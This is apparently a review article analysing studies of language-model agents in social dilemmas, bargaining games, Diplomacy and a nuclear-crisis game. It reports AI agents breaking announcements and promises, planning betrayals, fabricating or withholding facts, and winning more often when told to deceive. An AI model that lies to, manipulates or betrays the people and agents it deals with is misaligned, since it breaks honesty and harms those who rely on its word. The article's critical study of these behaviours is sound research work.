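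The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five players ran on the same model.

| Broken announcements (percent) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| El Farol bar | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
| Fishing | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Public goods | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
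| Weakest link | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

No model is consistently honest or dishonest across these games. The rates range from 0 percent for Claude in the weakest-link game to 98.6 percent for Llama in the El Farol game. Shi and colleagues sometimes attribute this range to a single model, but the widest range for any one model is Llama's, from 10.1 to 98.6 percent.

The prediction from the one-shot study held in some games and failed in others. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke nearly all its own announcements. In the weakest link, Claude Opus 4.6 kept all its own announcements, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had broken half of those assigned to it in the one-shot study. The comparison is rough because the second study used different models and repeated play.

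The private plans help separate lies from changes of mind. Shi and colleagues call a broken announcement premeditated if the plan already differed from the announcement. By their published figures, about 79 percent of the broken announcements in same-model groups were premeditated (93 percent for Llama, 74 percent for Claude and 65 percent for GPT-5.2). For GPT-5.2, the share was almost 100 percent in the diner's dilemma but only 4.5 percent in the volunteer's dilemma. When GPT-5.2 broke an announcement in the volunteer's dilemma, it had usually announced what it intended to do and then did something else after hearing the others.

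Some agents planned one action, announced another, and then did what they had announced. Claude did this in 22 percent of its turns in the El Farol game. An announcement that contradicts the agent's plan may well be a lie, but it would not be counted as a broken announcement if the agent then did what it had announced.

The plans are much better evidence of lying than a mismatch between words and actions alone. But the planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision.

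### Honesty without cooperation

Some groups broke far fewer announcements in later rounds, but they didn't always cooperate more. In the diner's dilemma, every Claude agent broke its announcement in the first round, and only 6 percent did in the second, because the agents had stopped promising to order the cheap dish. They still ordered the expensive one, and their average payoff stayed at 2, which is what each player gets when all five order it.

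The difference between honesty and cooperation is clearer in the public goods game, where two models became about equally honest but ended with different payoffs. Between the first round and the last, broken announcements fell from 97 to 5 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 100 to 8 percent for Claude. Each agent has 5 tokens and contributions are multiplied by 1.5, so an average contribution of *c* gives an average payoff of 5 + 0.5*c*. GPT-5.2's payoff ended at 5.03, which means its agents were contributing almost nothing and mostly announcing it truthfully. Claude's rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which means its agents ended up contributing about 2 tokens each.

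Other groups did not become more honest. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 percent of its announcements in every round of the diner's dilemma. In the volunteer's dilemma, the share it broke rose from 10 percent in the first round to 33 percent in the last. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to let others volunteer.

### Announcing the selfish act and cooperating

Llama and GPT-5.2 broke their announcements about equally often in the diner's dilemma, but in opposite directions. The expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, and the cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Five players split the bill equally, so each gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. If only one player orders the expensive dish, that player gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each.

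The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and got 2 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and averaged 2.99. The Llama agents had planned this in 98 percent of their turns, so they made false statements about their plans while cooperating almost perfectly.

The purpose of these announcements is unclear. A player who wanted to exploit the others would announce the cheap dish, as GPT-5.2 did, and hope that they ordered it. Since the Llama agents nearly always did the opposite of what they announced, a listener could have predicted their orders by reversing their announcements. Instead, the agents rated one another's trustworthiness at 1.07 out of 5, close to the lowest possible score, while all of them kept cooperating. A high rate of broken announcements is therefore not a measure of harm, or even of selfishness.

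In the El Farol game, the same habit hurt the agents' scores. Llama agents almost always said they would go to the bar and then stayed home, so they averaged 0.01 points. Two of the five could have gone and earned 10 points each without making anyone else worse off.

### Groups with more than one model

Shi and colleagues also tested groups in which one or two agents ran on one model and the rest on another. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent usually did badly.

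| Diner's dilemma | Lone agent's payoff | Majority's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama among four GPT-5.2 agents | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama among four Claude agents | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Claude among four Llama agents | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| One Claude among four GPT-5.2 agents | 2.00 | 2.00 |

These figures are for a lone agent that announced first. When the Llama agent announced last, after hearing everyone else, it did even worse, getting 0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −0.10 with Claude.

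Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to a mismatch in how models understand announcements. On their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and orders the cheap option when the others say they will, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as non-binding. But agents in all-Llama groups ordered the cheap option even though the others had announced the expensive one, so Llama doesn't need a promise of cooperation to cooperate.

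Their measure of compliance, which records how often an agent's action matched the other side's announcements, doesn't fit the explanation well either. The lone Llama agent matched the Claude agents' announcements 55 percent of the time, and they matched its announcements 80 percent of the time. A simpler explanation is that Llama is more inclined to order cheap. The payoffs imply that it did so in about half its rounds with Claude and a third with GPT-5.2, and each time the others gained at its expense. Running the same groups without announcements would help settle the question.

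The pattern also has an exception. In groups of two Llama agents and three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents were ahead by 2.85 points a round, according to the published figures.

Groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 had no payoff gap, because both models ordered the expensive dish. Shi and colleagues write that by the fourth round both models truthfully announced that they would. If so, they could have broken their announcements only in the first three of the ten rounds, or at most 30 percent of the time. This could be true of the groups with one GPT-5.2 agent and four Claude agents. But when one Claude agent announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents, Claude broke 44 percent of its announcements and GPT-5.2 broke 66 percent, so those groups can't have become fully truthful by the fourth round.

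The largest gap was in the El Farol game, although Shi and colleagues describe the differences there as minimal. A single Claude agent among four Llama agents averaged 7.40 points, and the Llama agents averaged 0.04. The Llama agents said they were going but stayed home, and Claude usually went anyway. Claude's gain did not reduce the Llama agents' scores, since staying home pays 0 however many others go. In the diner's dilemma, by contrast, a player who orders the expensive dish raises everyone's bill.

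### Promises in groups with a manager

Seyedin and colleagues (August 2026) looked for lies about intended cooperation in a public goods game. They compared how many tokens an agent said it would contribute with how many it gave, and flagged a message as deceptive if the gap was more than 5 tokens or a quarter of the stated amount. The prompt asked for the public message and the contribution in the same reply, so the agent couldn't have changed its mind after seeing that round's messages. This makes it more likely that a mismatch was a lie.

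The method is less reliable for vague messages. A program converted general statements of support for cooperation into a promise of about 17.5 tokens out of 20. An agent that said it believed in cooperation and then gave 12 tokens would count as deceptive, even though it hadn't named an amount.

Qwen Plus stood out even when it made explicit promises that named exact amounts, breaking 13.3 percent of the 143 it made. When agents could send only public messages, the researchers flagged 33.5 percent of its messages that contained a promise.

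Seyedin and colleagues then made one agent in each group a manager, with tokens to reward or punish the others. Qwen, which gave nothing in silent groups, contributed something in 56 to 76 percent of its turns under a manager. The researchers conclude that enforcement changes what agents do but not whether they lie, because their method still flagged 13 to 33 percent of Qwen's promises. But the groups with managers could also exchange messages, and Qwen had contributed about as often with messages alone, so the manager may have added little.

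The researchers also varied who could see the punishments. When everyone could see them, the deception rate was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3. When the punished agent didn't know who had punished it or why, the rates rose to 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 percent. Qwen's stayed at about 21 percent either way. Each condition had at most five games of 20 rounds, so Claude's 2.0 percent represents no more than ten messages. These increases are too small to show that the models' honesty depends on everyone seeing the punishments.

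In some versions, the agents elected the manager, and candidates could privately offer favors in return for votes. GPT-4o made no such offers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 made them only when the manager earned a salary of 5 tokens a round. Of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from vote to reward, the agents honored only 18 percent. Voters broke 39 percent and managers broke 33 percent.

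## Bargaining and persuasion with private information

A promise is about what the speaker will do, but the most important claims in bargaining are often about something the speaker already knows, such as what an item cost or the most they would pay for it. The other side usually can't check these claims, and telling the truth can cost the speaker money.

### Creating value and claiming it

A reservation price is the lowest price a seller will accept or the highest a buyer will pay. If a seller's cost is 40 and a buyer values the item at 100, any price in between leaves both better off, and the surplus, or total gain from trading, is 60. At a price of 60, the seller gains 20 and the buyer 40, so the seller gets one third of the surplus and the buyer two thirds. A price of 80 would reverse the shares without changing the total, so a negotiator who only moves the price is claiming value, not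 creating it.

Efficiency is the surplus that the two sides obtain as a percentage of the most they could have obtained. With one item and one price, they lose efficiency only by failing to agree or by agreeing late. If each round of delay reduces the surplus by 10 percent, an initial surplus of 60 falls to 0.9² × 60 = 48.6 by round three, so an agreement in that round is 81 percent efficient.

When a contract covers more than a price, its other terms can create value. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had a seller and a buyer agree on a quantity of goods, which affects their joint profit, and a total payment, which only divides it. The seller makes each unit for 30 and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. Assuming demand follows a bell curve with the study's spread, an order of 80 from a high-demand buyer yields an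 expected joint profit of about 2,160, compared with about 1,795 for an order of 60.

### Good contracts, agreed late

Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba play this game, with up to ten rounds of alternating offers and free messages. The models mostly played copies of themselves. The benchmark was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other side's moves. In this equilibrium, when the seller makes the first offer, a high-demand buyer accepts it at once. A low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which reveals that its demand is low, and the two sides agree in round two.

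| | Agreement (%) | Rounds | Efficiency before delay (%) | Efficiency after delay (%) | Loss-making deals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100.0 | 3.25 | 98.9 | 65.3 | 0.0 |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9 | 2.93 | 96.4 | 68.0 | 0.6 |
| Baseline models | 96.8 | 2.75 | 91.0 | 65.4 | 19.2 |
| All models | 98.9 | 2.98 | 95.4 | 66.2 | 6.5 |
| Equilibrium | 100.0 | 1.25 | 100.0 | 96.4 | – |

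The more capable models agreed on better terms and almost never accepted a contract that would lose them money. But they also took longer, so they did no better than the baseline models once losses from delay were counted. Qwen3-Max's efficiency was 98.7 percent before counting those losses and 50.8 percent after, the lowest of the nine.

The agents needed the extra rounds partly because sellers' opening offers averaged 60.5 units, halfway between the two likely levels of demand. By the study's formulas, an order of 60 units loses about 17 percent of the possible profit with a high-demand buyer and 38 percent with a low-demand one, so the agents had to search for a better quantity.

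The figure of 66.2 percent depends heavily on how steeply the experimenters discounted gains for delay. In three of the four settings, one side kept only 70 or 40 percent of its gains with each round. When both sides kept 90 percent, the models retained 74.7 percent of the surplus. Real agents exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test, not an estimate of actual losses. Still, the agents knew the discount rates and responded only weakly to them. They settled in an average of 2.63 rounds when the buyer kept 40 percent a round, compared with 3.39 when both sides kept 90 percent.

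The loss-making deals came mostly from GPT-4o-mini (36.2 percent of its deals) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0 percent), although the prompt instructed agents to refuse such deals. These were the only two models that didn't reason at length before answering, but also the two oldest, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age.

### Who gets the larger share

In theory, the more patient side gets most of the surplus. With a patient seller and a very impatient buyer, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 13 percent, but buyers played by the models got 40 percent. With the roles reversed, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 91 percent, but the models got 71 percent. The models responded to patience but stayed much closer to an even split than the theory predicts.

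Liang and Xu also conclude that a model's provider predicts who gains better than its capability does. When models played copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. But each average covers only three models, and the Qwen figures range from 53 to 91 percent, which is wider than the gap between the highest and lowest provider averages.

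Surplus shares from games between copies of the same model are also easy to misread, because they depend on how the model sells as well as how it buys. Qwen3-Max buyers took 91 percent of the surplus from Qwen3-Max sellers but only about 60 percent from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro sellers, so much of the 91 percent reflects how little Qwen3-Max demanded as a seller. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini in both roles. GPT-5.2 buyers took 52 percent from GPT-5-mini sellers, while GPT-5-mini buyers took 35 percent from GPT-5.2 sellers.

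Removing the messages and leaving only numerical offers made little difference. Agreement fell from 98.9 to 96.4 percent and efficiency before delay from 95.4 to 92.8 percent. Five of the nine models showed no detectable change in how they divided the surplus. Agents in this game did most of their bargaining through offers, although the survey by Feng and colleagues classes bargaining as communication-focused.

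Buyers can also use offers to mislead sellers. A high-demand buyer has a reason to act like a low-demand one, because a seller who knows that the buyer values the goods highly can ask for more. Liang and Xu classified the strategy behind each turn and found that high-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones at an average rate of 13.8 percent per negotiation. These buyers did so least when they were impatient, although the theory implies that impatience should make imitation more common.

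### High opening offers

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler deal, one item at one price, but neither side knew the other's reservation price. Five models from 2025 bargained over 600 listings in every pairing, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In a third of the listings, the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's value, so the right outcome was no deal.

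OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. When a profitable deal was possible, it took 77.0 percent of the surplus as a seller and 47.2 percent as a buyer, and it closed more deals than any other model. Its opening price as a seller averaged about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the others, but it then lowered its price quickly. For an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 100 to the buyer, o3 would open at about 122 and the others at about 80. A 77 percent share of the surplus would mean a final price of about 86.

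Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and took only 24.3 percent of the surplus. Its concessions didn't secure more agreements, as its deal rate of 86.4 percent was the lowest of any buyer.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute o3's success to opening high and conceding gradually, which lets a seller discover how much each buyer will pay. That is plausible, but o3 differs from the other four models in more than its opening offers, and those other differences could also explain its success. The prompt also recommended aggressive openings, so the tournament partly measured how well models followed that advice. Assigning the opening price at random would provide a stronger test.

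Other evidence on aggressive bargaining is mixed. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), purpose-built statistical agents earned more than people or language models by making aggressive proposals, even though other players often rejected them. But *LLM Rationalis?* finds that language models take extreme positions whatever their leverage, while people adapt to the situation, so a high opening does not always show skill. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that "warmer" agents did better in a large AI negotiation competition. This need not conflict with o3's success, because an agent can ask for a very high price in friendly language.

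Pressure can also destroy value. When o3 was the buyer and no profitable deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 percent of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent. When o3 was also the seller, it never sold at a loss in such cases.

### Training a model to hold out

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small Qwen3 models. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, then bargained with GPT-4.1 under reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns the highest reward.

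Imitation raised the models' share of the surplus in every test, often doubling it, but they usually closed fewer deals. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, the 14-billion-parameter model closed 97.3 percent of the possible deals before training and 49.3 percent after. Trained sellers took at most 68 percent of the surplus from closed deals in any price range, so once failed deals are counted, this one captured at most about 34 percent of the available surplus, down from about 38 percent before training. As a buyer, the 8-billion-parameter model started from a much lower level and increased both its share of the surplus and the number of deals it closed.

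Reinforcement learning largely reversed these changes. The larger model's deal rate as a seller rose to 99.0 percent, while its share fell back to 40.2 percent, close to its original 39.4 percent. This happened because the reward did not penalize losses. A seller with a cost of 40 who accepted 35 lost 5 but received a reward of zero, the same as for walking away, while any profitable deal earned more than zero. The models therefore had a reason to close deals but almost none to refuse bad ones. When the smaller model was selling to o3-mini and no profitable deal existed, it still made a deal in 0.25 percent of cases after imitation and 6.5 percent after reinforcement learning. An explicit penalty for losses might fix this, though Bergemann and colleagues have not yet tested one.

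### Knowing what the other side wants

Negotiators who know the other side's priorities can give up terms they value little in return for terms they value more. For example, a seller who learns that a buyer badly wants a particular interior can offer it for a higher price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. Two agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. Each agent had private weights for the terms, and some also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations in each condition.

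The table shows the results on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is an agent's ideal contract.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got worse. These averages appear to leave out failed negotiations. If failures count as zero, the seller's result still falls, from about 0.39 to 0.31, but the buyer's stays at about 0.56. The failure rate is noisy (only 5 percent of negotiations failed in another run with neither side informed), so the size of the seller's loss is uncertain, but there is no sign that the list helped the seller.

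The reasoning traces show that informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly, but they didn't ask for anything in return for concessions. When sellers gave way on the car model or the interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when buyers gave way. Similarly, GPT-4 predicted its partner's moves in Battle of the Sexes but didn't act on the predictions.

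Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name one thing to give and one to ask for before every offer. Among informed agents, the failure rate rose from 13 to 20 percent, and the contracts were no closer to the point where neither side can gain without hurting the other. Naming a trade was evidently not enough to keep it intact through several rounds of counteroffers.

The model's softness as a seller could come from a lack of ability or a tendency to accommodate. As a buyer, the same model tended to hold back what it believed the seller wanted, so it could withhold concessions. Its softness may therefore come from how it treats the seller's role. Qwen3-Max was also the weakest seller in Liang and Xu's games between flagship models, so the problem may be worse in the Qwen family.

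*PieArena* (2026) finds that leading models perform at the level of business-school students in negotiation exercises, so poor use of information doesn't necessarily make models worse bargainers than people.

An agent that bargains for a person also has to know what that person wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each had a short chat with Claude about their reading, and agents then traded books on their behalf. The agents' rankings agreed with the employees' on 61 percent of pairs of books, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the employees, and less because of how the agents traded.

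### Claims that can be checked

In these bargaining games, neither side could verify what the other said about its costs or needs. Outside such games, people can often verify part of what they hear. An employer, for example, can confirm a job applicant's degree but not their enthusiasm. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MixTalk, a game that combines verifiable and unverifiable claims.

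A sender sees 12 or 24 facts about something such as a used car, half of which can be checked. It writes a message to a receiver, and each fact it states lowers its payoff. The receiver can make a few checks, which lower its own payoff, and then estimates all the facts, including any the sender left out. The receiver earns more for accurate estimates. The sender earns more if the receiver is accurate about some facts and overestimates others, but it incurs a penalty if a check exposes a false claim.

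Mahmud and colleagues measure omission, fabrication and exaggeration. Omission is leaving out a fact, which can deceive without any false statement. Fabrication and exaggeration are both false claims, and either can be a lie. They differ only in whether the receiver can check the claim. A false claim about the car's mileage is fabrication because the receiver can check it, while a false claim about how carefully the last owner drove is exaggeration, however wild it is.

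Checking discourages fabrication by creating a risk of exposure. Suppose a sender gains 2 points from a false claim that goes unchecked and loses 6 if a check exposes it. Lying then raises the sender's expected score only if the chance of a check is below one in four. A receiver who checks three of six claims at random removes the incentive to lie, but one who can check only one does not. Exaggeration carries no such risk, so a sender has a reason to shift its falsehoods to facts that nobody can check.

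Whether a sender gains by withholding information depends on what the receiver infers from silence. Suppose that cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100, sellers can prove quality for free, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect 50, so sellers of cars above 50 prove their quality. The remaining cars then average 25, so sellers of cars above 25 do the same, and so on until almost everyone discloses. If proof costs 10, however, sellers of cars below 20 stay silent. A seller with a car of quality 20 earns 10 either way, because proving quality brings a price of 20 minus the cost of 10, and buyers pay 10 for an unproven car.

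Mahmud and colleagues tested the effect of letting the receiver check the sender's claims, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When the receiver could not check anything, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about any fact the sender mentioned, fabrication nearly disappeared, but the sender left out more unfavorable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with automatic checks and least accurate without checks. The version without checks also made claims free, which may have contributed to the increase in false claims.

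In the full tournament, five models played both roles. The table shows how they behaved as senders with 12 facts. Omission is the share of facts left out, weighted by importance to the sender. The next two columns measure the size of false claims, weighted the same way.

| Sender | Omission | Exaggeration | Fabrication | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
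| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

Lying about checkable facts seems to have earned little. GPT-5-mini did as well as Grok while fabricating a fifth as much, and GPT-4.1-mini, which made essentially no false claims, beat Gemini 3 Flash. With 24 facts, Grok left out much more and cut its fabrication to 0.09, while Kimi's stayed at 0.20. Receivers caught Kimi more often, and Grok overtook Kimi.

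Receivers can also check too much. GPT-4.1-mini's estimates were as accurate as GPT-5-mini's in the 12-fact game, but it spent so much on checks that its average payoff was −0.20, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5-mini. Grok had the same problem to a lesser degree. Mahmud and colleagues gave it a spending limit and a summary of how often the tournament's most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim. In the 24-fact game, its checking costs fell by about 19 percent with no loss of accuracy.

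## Alliances, threats and betrayal in long games

A player who can't check a claim can still judge the speaker by past behavior, which in a long game becomes the main evidence for believing a promise or a threat. With more than two players, each also has to decide whom to work with. Two weak players can stop a strong one if they coordinate, so they have to discuss who will do what, and their moves then show whether they meant what they said.

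Nothing enforces such an alliance. Suppose two allies each gain one territory a year by cooperating, and either could seize three at once by attacking the other, which would end the alliance. With five years left, an ally gains more by cooperating for the rest of the game than by attacking, but with two years left, attacking gains more. If the game can have just one winner, both allies know that attacking may become the better choice, so each has a reason to attack first. Other players who see the attack, though, may refuse to ally with the attacker.

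Credibility is how far others expect a player to carry out a particular promise or threat. Reputation is what they believe about the player in general, based on earlier conduct. Betrayal means breaking a commitment that another player relied on, to gain at that player's expense. A betrayal is planned if the player intended to break the commitment when making it, as with broken announcements in short games. A player who meant to keep a promise but abandoned it when a third player attacked was responding to changed circumstances.

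### One round of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The board has 75 provinces, of which 34 contain supply centers, and a player can maintain one army or fleet for each center they control. Each power starts with three or four centers, and a player who reaches 18 wins. Every game year has a spring and a fall round. In each round, players negotiate in private, then secretly write orders for their units, and all orders take effect at once.

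All units are equally strong, so one unit alone can't drive another out of a province. A second unit, which may belong to another player, can support the attack and make it two against one. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which England encourages Germany to move into Sweden, from where Germany could take St. Petersburg from Russia, and promises support. If Germany agrees, it must order its fleet to Sweden, and England must order its fleet in Norway to support the move. But Germany could agree and then attack Norway, and England would find out only when the orders were revealed.

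Germany might instead send its fleet to Denmark to defend against France, without telling England. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as deception too, because England still expects a fleet in Sweden. Under the definition above, it is a broken commitment but not a planned betrayal.

### Cicero's honesty and its tactics

Meta's Cicero (2022) was the first well-known system to play Diplomacy in ordinary English. It combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with a separate planning system. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game. Meta had trained it to behave honestly and publicized that effort.

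*AI Deception* (2023) challenges that account with examples from Cicero's own games. In one, Cicero made a commitment that, according to the paper, it never intended to keep. In another, it broke an agreement with a human player by attacking. In a third, it explained its absence during a ten-minute technical failure with a story about a girlfriend.

The records make clear that Cicero broke deals, but it is harder to establish that it planned to break them. Cicero chose its moves first and then wrote messages to fit them. If it changed its moves after sending a message, a statement that was accurate when written became a broken commitment. Showing that Cicero planned a betrayal would require a record of the moves it intended when it made the promise. The girlfriend story was false, but a model trained on human conversation could have produced it without trying to gain trust.

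Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how much Cicero's success depended on talk by having it play 180 games against copies of itself. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages. They used full English in 60 games, only messages about moves in another 60, and random messages from old games in the other 60. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centers. The most useful kind of message added only 0.2 centers compared with random messages, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9. Tactics evidently mattered far more than talk in these games, though people might respond to Cicero's messages differently than its copies did.

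Cicero won nearly all of about two dozen games with people. The human players could reliably identify it, and Wongkamjan and colleagues found it less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans. This is consistent with *AI Deception*, since a system can break some deals and still deceive less than the people it plays against.

### Promises between general-purpose models

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets any language model play Diplomacy without the special training Cicero needed. The software describes the board in text and lists nearby enemies and available moves. The models exchange public and private messages, write themselves a private summary, and then submit orders. In the standard test, the model under study plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model.

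Duffy and colleagues also tracked the promises four models made over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises, and another judged whether the next orders kept them. Overall, the models broke between 35.2 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2 percent (Kimi K2) of their promises.

| Promises broken (percent) | Neutrality | Defense | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4 | 18.9 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
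| Qwen3 | 25.3 | 34.1 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral Small | 23.2 | 28.7 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9 | 49.3 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would limit their freedom most. A simpler explanation is that promises of support and joint attack are harder to carry out. A model can stay neutral by leaving a neighbor alone, but supporting an ally requires a correctly written order. The prompt listed possible supports for the model's own units, but the model had to work out supports for other powers itself. According to the prompt, models also wouldn't see the full negotiations when writing orders, so a promise could be lost if the summary left it out. The judging was also imprecise. Suggestions beginning with "Let's" counted as promises, and repeated judgments of 50 messages agreed only moderately.

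Defense promises, mostly non-aggression pacts, are easier to keep, so breaking them is better evidence of betrayal. Kimi K2 broke about half of its defense promises, and Gemini broke fewer than a fifth.

Kimi K2 also treated weak and strong opponents differently in two games that Duffy and colleagues describe. As France, it threatened Italy, played by Devstral-Small, with war unless Italy withdrew two armies. Italy complied fully, and Kimi K2 invaded about a year and a half later. Its private diary entry on the invasion describes the military advantage but doesn't show whether Kimi K2 had planned to attack when it made the offer. As Turkey, it faced Russia, played by OpenAI's o3, and gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire although it could have defended the city. Russia kept advancing and eliminated Kimi K2, which passed on intelligence about Italy as a parting gesture.

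Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that Kimi K2 adapts to its opponent's strength. With only one game of each kind, the difference could also come from board position, since France was dominant and Turkey was under attack. Having the same two models swap sides would help separate these explanations.

The researchers also compared o3 and Kimi K2 with and without negotiation. Without it, o3 scored 3.1 points higher than Kimi K2, but with it the lead was only 0.65 points. They suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take their territory. But the margins of error are so wide that the change in o3's lead could easily be due to chance.

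### How people and models word their offers

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied negotiation style rather than promises. They used a language model to label messages from about 4,000 human games for eight tactics. Three concern the game: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, and giving reasons. The other five are social: building rapport, apologizing, complimenting, reassuring, and expressing personal thoughts.

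Players who used any of these tactics more often tended to gain more supply centers that year. Discussing moves had the strongest link to gains, but it accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in them. The causation could also be reversed, since a player with good prospects has more moves to discuss.

Li and colleagues then had three small models write the next message at 1,000 points in human games. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning differed most from it, especially in discussing moves and sharing information. All three models used reassurance and personal thoughts less than people did. Further training on 18,420 messages from people who went on to gain centers made the models' style more human.

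The researchers didn't test whether this made the models win more often. Lying isn't one of the eight tactics, so a more human style could come with more deception or less.

### A conquest game with secret goals

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a game designed to make negotiation matter more than it does in Diplomacy. Four players fight over a small map of 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of conquering two diagonally opposite regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On their turn, they can open one private conversation and send troops to strengthen an opponent. Deals are not binding, and the first player to reach their goal wins.

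In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted its support for several more turns, and then attacked it to win. Yellow's private reasoning makes this much better evidence of planned betrayal than a broken deal alone would be.

O'Neill and colleagues ran 82 games in which one person faced three agents, then replayed the same starting positions with only agents. People won 41.5 percent of their games. When agents took the people's seats, a mixed group of six models won 22.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 percent. People were tougher negotiators than the mixed group. They reached a deal in 83.5 percent of negotiations, compared with 94.0 percent for the mixed group, and rarely promised troops to an opponent.

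The paper's abstract describes people as significantly less reliable partners than the models, but the results only partly support this. People kept 65.4 percent of their agreements and the mixed group kept 70.2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7 percent, significantly more than people did. But an agent can keep a deal while misleading its partner about why it wants one. Judging by its private reasoning, Gemini sent a deceptive message in 31.2 percent of its negotiations, compared with 20.2 percent for the mixed group.

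The researchers then changed the agents' instructions or their freedom to negotiate, using 162 starting positions.

| Change to the agent | Games won (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2 |
| No negotiation | 12.3 |
| Told to deal with only one opponent | 16.7 |
| Told to bargain harder | 30.9 |
| Told to seek more support | 30.9 |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7 |

The agents did clearly worse when they could not negotiate. Deception helped, but there is no good evidence that it worked better than harder bargaining, since its advantage was only 1.8 points, or about three games in 162. Telling agents to deceive raised the share of negotiations with a deceptive message from 21.1 to 83.0 percent, while the share of agreements kept fell only from 70.6 to 62.2 percent. The opponents were all language models, which accept most deals, and people might have been harder to exploit.

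### Signals and actions in a nuclear crisis

Threats raise the same credibility problem as promises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which didn't have to match the signal. The 30 options ranged from surrender, through diplomatic protest and conventional war, to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000 for scoring and analysis, but the models saw only the descriptions.

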